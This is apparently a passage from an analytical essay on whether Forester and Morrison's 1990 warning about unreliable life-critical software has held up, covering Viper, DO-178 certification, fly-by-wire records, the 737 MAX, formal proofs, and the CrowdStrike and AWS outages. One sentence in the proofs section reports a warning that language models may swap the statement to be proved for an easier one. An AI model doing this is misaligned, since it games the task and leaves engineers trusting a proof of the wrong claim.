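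The condition fits badly with the article's main claim. If computers are unreliable because they are discrete-state devices with too many states to test, they will still be discrete-state devices in fifty years. The condition makes more sense if the trouble lies in current methods, and the conclusion says that existing techniques "do not as yet" provide software of assured quality. That claim is weaker than inherent unreliability and easier to defend.

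Forester and Morrison also asked whether programmers who build life-critical systems should be more honest about the dangers and limitations, whether those programmers have an obligation if a system fails, and what ethical status warranties and disclaimers have. They wanted governments, buyers and the public to take up these questions urgently, because they didn't expect vendors to publicize the shortcomings of their own products.

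Within weeks, a dispute reached the press over Viper, a processor that the Ministry of Defence had developed for safety-critical work. The ministry's laboratory and a licensee, Charter Technologies, claimed that the chip's design conformed to a formal specification. *Computer Weekly* reported, in a story reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1990), that Teknis, which was building a railway crossing system with Viper in Australia, was threatening legal action for alleged misrepresentation. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University had warned the laboratory in May 1988 that such claims were misleading and could have "catastrophic results" if people took them to mean that design failure was impossible. Charter said it saw Cohn's report only a year later. Consultants working for NASA concluded that nobody had formally verified Viper. The ministry called this "a matter of interpretation" and said that no Viper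 chip was known to have failed.

### Gillespie, Mellor and Leveson

David Gillespie replied to the ban on the same day as Leveson. He argued that the danger comes from the complexity of the task, whether or not computers do it. Air traffic control would still be complex and prone to error if it were done with relays or by people holding spotting glasses. People might have managed it safely when there were few aircraft, but computers probably would have too. He said controllers had turned to computers because humans are even less reliable in overwhelmingly large systems. Instead of a ban, he proposed learning to use computers "without biting off more than we can chew".

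This exposes a gap in the article, because a ban is only safer if whatever replaces the computer is safer. But Gillespie gave no figures for human controllers either, and a society could also choose to do less of a dangerous task, for example by flying fewer planes. The task is also not always to blame when a system fails. On 26 October 1992 London's ambulance service switched the whole city from manual to computer-aided dispatch at once. The city was no more complicated than it had been the day before, but Knight recounts that the new system became practically useless as calls increased during the day, and that the delays probably caused deaths or injuries.

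Mellor left it to the readers of the RISKS Digest to debate whether the ban was too strong. He pointed out that modest reliability is often enough, which removes the case for a general ban. The case for a partial ban largely stands, since some applications need far more reliability than engineers can demonstrate. Bev Littlewood took a similar position. Scientific American's *The Risks of Software* (1992) suggested that uncertainty about reliability may mean limiting a computer's role where software is critical for safety.

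Even modest targets can be hard to check. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, a level of reliability that is feasible to test. Knight reports that it passed only 48 percent of its test cases. For many of the others, the testers couldn't tell whether it had passed.

Leveson said she didn't want to enter the basic argument, but her comments probably weakened it most. She explained that system safety engineers work with hazards, which are states that could lead to an accident if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The designer of an air traffic control system can't control the weather or a pilot's attention but can try to keep aircraft at least, say, 500 feet apart, so engineers treat the loss of that separation as the hazard. They then try to make sure no single failure can lead to disaster.

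This is why she objected to calling a system safety-critical only if its failure alone would cause a catastrophe. Well-designed systems rarely allow one component to cause an accident, so almost nothing meets that definition. A man from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the research organization MITRE had told her that air traffic control software wasn't safety-critical, because it only informed controllers, who might notice a mistake. The rules for airborne software had a similar loophole. If an automatic landing system had a backup, developers could treat the main system as less critical and test it less, and by the same reasoning they could test the backup less too.

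Leveson's approach offers a way to use unreliable software safely, but only if something independent of the software can prevent an accident. She noted that some airborne systems could already crash an aircraft on their own, in violation of basic safety principles, and that the industry was moving in that direction. The moratorium still looks reasonable for those systems.

### Certification instead of a ban

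Aviation authorities kept certifying airborne software rather than adopt a moratorium. They used guidelines from RTCA, a US standards body. The version in force in 1990, DO-178A, set no reliability figures for software. Mellor described it as a set of quality assurance practices and said approval depended on documents, such as test plans and results, showing that the developer had followed them.

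Its successor, DO-178B, came out in 1992. RTCA wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Carreno (1993) noted in *UK interim defence procurement standard 00-55* that it was in wide use by 1993. Developers assign software to one of five levels according to how bad the consequences of a failure could be, and must produce more evidence at the higher levels. DO-178C followed in 2011. It kept this approach and added a supplement on using formal proof as part of the evidence.

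These guidelines avoid the problem of measuring one failure in a billion hours by setting requirements for the process instead. *The Use of Formal Methods* objects that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal link between the process and the quality of the product, which depends on how well people did the work. Forester and Morrison could fairly have said that process-based assurance wasn't what they had asked for.

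Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, now requires semiformal or formal verification of the design at its three highest levels, according to a bug report on Openwall (2026).

### The record of computer-controlled airliners

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, two years before the article came out. It is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so computers relay the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. They can block commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. If digital computers were as dangerous as Forester and Morrison feared, they should have caused deaths on the A320.

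Fly-by-wire jets, which pilots control through computers, have 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, averaged over ten years, compared with 0.14 for the previous generation, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, which the computers should prevent by limiting how the aircraft can be flown, are 91 percent rarer. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79 percent of fly-by-wire flights. The comparison also leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, in which a fly-by-wire Boeing 787 lost thrust and 260 people died, because investigators hadn't settled the cause. Including the crash would raise the fly-by-wire rate by less than 0.01 per million flights.

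Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) allows a better comparison, because it separates individual types over their whole time in service. These are the rates per million departures:

| Type | Main flight controls | Fatal hull losses | All hull losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | Conventional | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 737-600/-700/-800/-900 | Conventional | 0.08 | 0.16 |
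| A318/A319/A320/A321 | Fly-by-wire | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| A320neo family | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | Conventional, with added software | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The second and third rows are almost the same. The A320 family entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so its record is perhaps a little better than it looks. Still, most of the improvement since the older 737s seems to have come from things both fleets share, such as training, regulation and better navigation, which also relies on computers. The data are good evidence that fly-by-wire didn't make flying more dangerous, but weaker evidence that it made flying much safer.

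The flight record also can't show that anyone has met the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Fly-by-wire jets had made over 257 million flights by the end of 2023, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*. At the industry's recent average of about 2.4 hours per flight, that is roughly 600 million hours. Even if software had caused no catastrophic failures in those hours, the rule of three would only support a rate below about five per billion hours, and only if many different programs were treated as one.

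### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the MAX would feel to pilots like the earlier 737. MCAS used readings from a sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. In both crashes, Fortune (2020) reported, a single failed sensor wrongly triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

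Boeing had relied on pilots to correct any MCAS malfunction, though most of them didn't know the system existed. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. AirInsight reported that investigators for a US House committee found Boeing had also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA. Boeing could treat the software as less critical because a human was supposed to catch its errors, a mistake Leveson had described in 1990.

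A moratorium on life-critical software would have prevented these crashes, but Forester and Morrison's reasons for wanting one don't explain why the crashes happened. Given a false reading, MCAS did roughly what Boeing had designed it to do, rather than jumping into a wild state or shutting down. A proof that the code met its detailed specification would probably have succeeded, because the specification itself was the problem. The committee found that MCAS violated Boeing's broader guideline that it should not interfere objectionably with the pilots' flying, but "objectionably" is too vague to use in a mathematical proof.

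Boeing knew how to build systems with more safeguards. Knight describes the flight controls of its fly-by-wire 777, which have three separate channels, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers. For the MAX, the FAA required data from two sensors, among other changes, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The two-sensor requirement removed a single point of failure while keeping the computer.

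The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX reflect badly on certification. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report written by Democratic staff, treated the crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

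### How far proofs reach now

Formal verification is no longer confined to small programs. In 2002 Knight considered it desirable but limited in its uses. By June 2026, according to the Lean project (2026), which develops a language for computer-checked proofs, Amazon was running privacy software backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof. The software generated one kind of random noise more than twice as fast as an unverified rival. Microsoft was rewriting its core cryptographic library and verifying the code as its engineers wrote it, without restricting them to a simplified style.

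AI has removed much of the labour of proving programs correct. Bowne and Spindler (2026) explain in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* that agents produced the proof for lean-zip, a verified version of a widely used compression program. Proof size is also much less of an obstacle. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

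The objection about "relative consistency" has held up better. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a programmer's attack on lean-zip with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors. But one input could make the program unusable, because the specification didn't rule this out, and another fault lay in the unverified software that runs every Lean program. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in cryptographic code that the company Cryspen had verified, two of them in the mathematical specification. Cryspen had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code, and it accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith.

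Proof checkers have bugs too. Openwall's report described one in Lean in the summer of 2026. Weeks later, Trail of Bits found another and used it to make Lean accept a short, fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed both bugs. Even a proof of consistency therefore depends on some software that people have to trust, though these bugs don't make the long proof wrong.

AI also creates a new version of the specification problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace the statement it was asked to prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker will accept the result because it is a valid proof of the easier statement. Someone still has to check whether the specification describes what the system should do, including when a sensor fails.

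## Did the warning hold up, and who took it up?

Forester and Morrison wanted governments, computer buyers and the public to hear their warning. It reached people who never saw *Futures*, mostly through summaries, a translation and their book.

### From a newspaper to a Brazilian journal

Forester had already published some of the material as journalism. Forester and Morrison's bibliography lists two of his 1989 articles from *The Australian*, one titled "Programming or chaos: a litany of great and grating software disasters".

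*World Press Review* summarized the article in August 1990, and the summary then appeared in the RISKS Digest. Many computer professionals probably first read the argument in this version, which Mellor called "very short and over-simplified". By 7 September, contributors had moved on from the article to comparing analogue and digital controls in general, and Leveson had titled a post "Complexity, reliability, and meaningless arguments".

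A Brazilian management journal published the Portuguese translation. The translated title uses *insegurança*, which can mean a lack of safety or of security, so it suggests a broader problem than "unreliability" does. The translation brought the argument to managers, who buy computer systems and were one of the groups Forester and Morrison had wanted to reach.

Only one of the eight chapters in their book *Computer Ethics* was about unreliable computers. Thomas, in *Review of Computer Ethics*, called the book "fun and worth reading" and thought its hypothetical cases and questions would suit university classes. He wrote far more about piracy and hacking than about unreliability. For instance, he objected that the book grouped hackers with people who spread viruses, although hackers need working networks and strongly oppose viruses. He didn't mention the proposal to keep computers out of life-critical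 work.

In *Megatrends or Megamistakes*, Forester (1992) included unreliable software in a wider attack on technology forecasting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, published the essay in its newsletter that December. Forester listed unreliable software, computer crime, software theft, hacking, viruses and the invasion of privacy as effects of information technology that the pundits hadn't predicted. The list closely follows the chapters of the book.

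Forester spent more time on predictions that had failed. Analysts had expected at least 250,000 industrial robots in the United States by 1990, but there were 37,000. Viewtron, a home shopping and banking service in Florida, signed up only 5,000 customers and lost $50 million before it closed. An IBM study had estimated that businesses still kept 95 percent of their information on paper. He concluded that computers were useful tools but had not changed society much.

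This is in tension with the 1990 article. If shops still took cash and offices still kept paper, people had something to fall back on when a computer failed, so society was less vulnerable than Forester and Morrison had suggested. Since then, home banking, online shopping and remote work have become ordinary, and there is much less cash and paper to fall back on. The warning about dependence has held up partly because Forester's doubts about the technology turned out to be wrong.

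### Few confirmed citations

Mellor's critique used the article to argue for measuring reliability. Other scholarly citations of the *Futures* article itself are hard to confirm, and two scholars who wrote about closely related subjects in the 1990s did not cite it.

Brian Martin, who taught science and technology studies at the University of Wollongong in Australia, published *Technological vulnerability* in 1996. None of its 36 notes cites Forester and Morrison. On computers, he cited a book by Neumann, a 1993 volume edited by Jacques Berleur and colleagues, and Littlewood and Strigini's article in *Scientific American*.

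Quarantelli (1997), of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, came even closer to their thesis in *The Computer Based Information/Communication Revolution*. He was certain that computers would cause a new kind of disaster, and he repeated this in an expanded version with almost the same title (Quarantelli, 1998). He cited neither the article nor the book, although he used the same study of the Setagaya telephone fire by Takanashi and colleagues. Worry about dependence on computers was spreading in the 1990s, but people could arrive at it without this article.

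### Risk and vulnerability

Martin distinguished technological risk from technological vulnerability, which would have helped Forester and Morrison sort their cases. He defined risk as the danger that a technology poses to the public, whether it breaks down or works normally, and vulnerability as the chance that an outside event stops a whole system from doing its job. He found vulnerability more useful where the damage could be enormous but the odds were hard to work out, because the cause lay mainly in social processes outside the system. One of his examples was the sabotage of vital programs in telephone systems, banks or factories.

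The Therac-25 overdoses fall under risk, as does Julie Engle's death if the machine's program was at fault. The Sydney cable sabotage is clearly vulnerability. Exxon's lost tapes are closer to risk, because Martin counted the people who run a system, and their routines, as part of it. The classification of the Setagaya fire depends on where one draws the system's boundary, since the fire was an internal accident for the telephone company but an outside event for anyone who relied on its lines.

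Forester and Morrison's idea of social vulnerability covers both internal breakdowns and outside events, because one system's breakdown is an outside event for every system that depends on it. Quarantelli gave the example of a minor fire that disabled a telephone switching centre in Hinsdale, Illinois. It disrupted voice and data services to more than half a million residents and businesses for between two days and three weeks. Chicago's main airport closed temporarily, and shops couldn't check credit cards. Returned books piled up in a network of 57 libraries whose connections ran through Hinsdale. Business losses and repairs cost $200 million to $300 million, by a conservative estimate.

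Martin also asked who benefits from a vulnerability. Many companies profit from an activity that creates a danger but gain nothing from the danger itself. He thought that in such cases people can easily agree that reducing the danger would be good, and then argue about the cost. Price Waterhouse's study of the cost of quality suggests that software vendors fit this description.

### Perrow's assessment in 2008

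Perrow (2008) argued in a draft paper, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, that software failed all the time but had not yet caused a catastrophe for society. He relied on three Canadian researchers who had counted 347 well-documented failures affecting critical infrastructure between 1994 and 2005. The annual number rose to about 62 in 2005, and the failures became more severe. Three quarters of the failures involved software, including attacks by hackers. The failures disrupted airports, hospitals and parts of government but caused few deaths, most of them apparently in aircraft accidents.

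The researchers took their cases from the RISKS forum, so the count has the same reporting problems as Neumann's lists. Perrow mentioned an estimate that 80 percent of failures go unreported, and he recognized that the increase might only reflect wider use of software. Wider use matters much less as an objection about vulnerability than about reliability, because if software fails at the same rate but runs in twice as many hospitals, patients will still face about twice as many failures.

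Perrow thought a software failure killing 1,000 or more people might be five or ten years away. More than 18 years later, nobody appears to have documented one on that scale. The two 737 MAX crashes together killed about a third of that number.

He also argued that faulty code rarely causes a failure by itself, and that bad specifications and bad management matter much more in most systems. In 2004 the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, failed because a countdown timer in its software reached zero. The failure disrupted 800 flights and led to at least five near-collisions. Experts knew about the bug and were preparing a patch. In the meantime, the FAA had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but they missed that month's restart. The backup system failed within a minute.

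Perrow drew lessons from this about neglected warnings and centralized systems, and his theory explains why a known bug could still disrupt 800 flights. But the fault itself closely resembles the Therac-25's counter, since the software ran normally until it reached one particular state and then stopped altogether. Forester and Morrison's theory explains why the program failed.

His ranking of causes also depends on how he labelled the cases. He discussed the Therac-25 under specification errors, although Leveson and Turner had found coding faults behind the overdoses. The Patriot missile failure of 1991, which killed 28 American soldiers, originated in a rounding error that grew for as long as the system stayed on. But he treated it as a management failure because the operators hadn't restarted the system and the patch arrived a day late.

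Perrow's argument about architecture has held up better. In a modular system, the parts of each module depend heavily on one another, but the modules are largely independent, so trouble tends to stay in the module where it starts. It can spread much further in an integrated system. Perrow blamed managers for choosing integration and centralization to gain a competitive advantage, save fairly small sums or avoid inconvenience. He mainly feared that attackers would exploit the resulting systems.

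His account of the US Veterans Administration offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Its decentralized medical records system kept working through Hurricane Katrina, so the records of more than 40,000 displaced veterans remained accessible. After officials moved to centralize the system, an operator's error in August 2007 took 17 medical facilities offline for a day. A hurricane and an operator's error are very different tests, so the comparison is weak evidence that centralization caused the outage.

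Accidents can also spread through a shared supplier. In August 2007, so many people downloaded Microsoft's updates at once that they overloaded Skype, an internet phone company with 220 million subscribers. The load exposed a bug that had been dormant for four years, and Skype was down for two days.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon

A much larger failure of this kind came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs in the core of Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

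CrowdStrike later explained that the update used a template with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In earlier tests and updates, the 21st field had accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require something specific in that field. The program read past the end of its list and crashed, and Windows crashed with it because the program ran in the core of the operating system.

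CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again by 29 July. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the failure directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

The crash fits Forester and Morrison's account well, because one untested state caused a total failure. It gives less support to their claim that thorough testing is impossible. One test with a specific value in the last field would have exposed the fault, so CrowdStrike didn't need to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Releasing the update to a few customers first would also have limited the damage. The reach of the failure fits Perrow's account better, because thousands of organizations ran the same program with the same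 privileged access and received the same update almost at once.

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, had a more complicated failure on 20 October 2025. Two automated processes in its Northern Virginia region were updating the internet address records of a database service, DynamoDB. One was running late and put an outdated set into use just as the other was deleting outdated sets. This left the service with no address, so other programs couldn't find it.

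Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then, other Amazon services that depended on the database had built up a backlog, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks were among those affected. CyberCube, which models insurance losses, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

The trigger again fits Forester and Morrison's account, since it required a rare sequence of events, much like the quick correction that set off the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler. But Perrow's account better explains why the harm spread so far. An empty address record in one region could do so much damage only because Amazon's own services and many other companies relied on the same database.

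Both outages support the prediction that society would become more vulnerable, but the proposed ban probably wouldn't have prevented either, because few people would have called a security program or a rented database life-critical, even though hospitals had come to depend on them.
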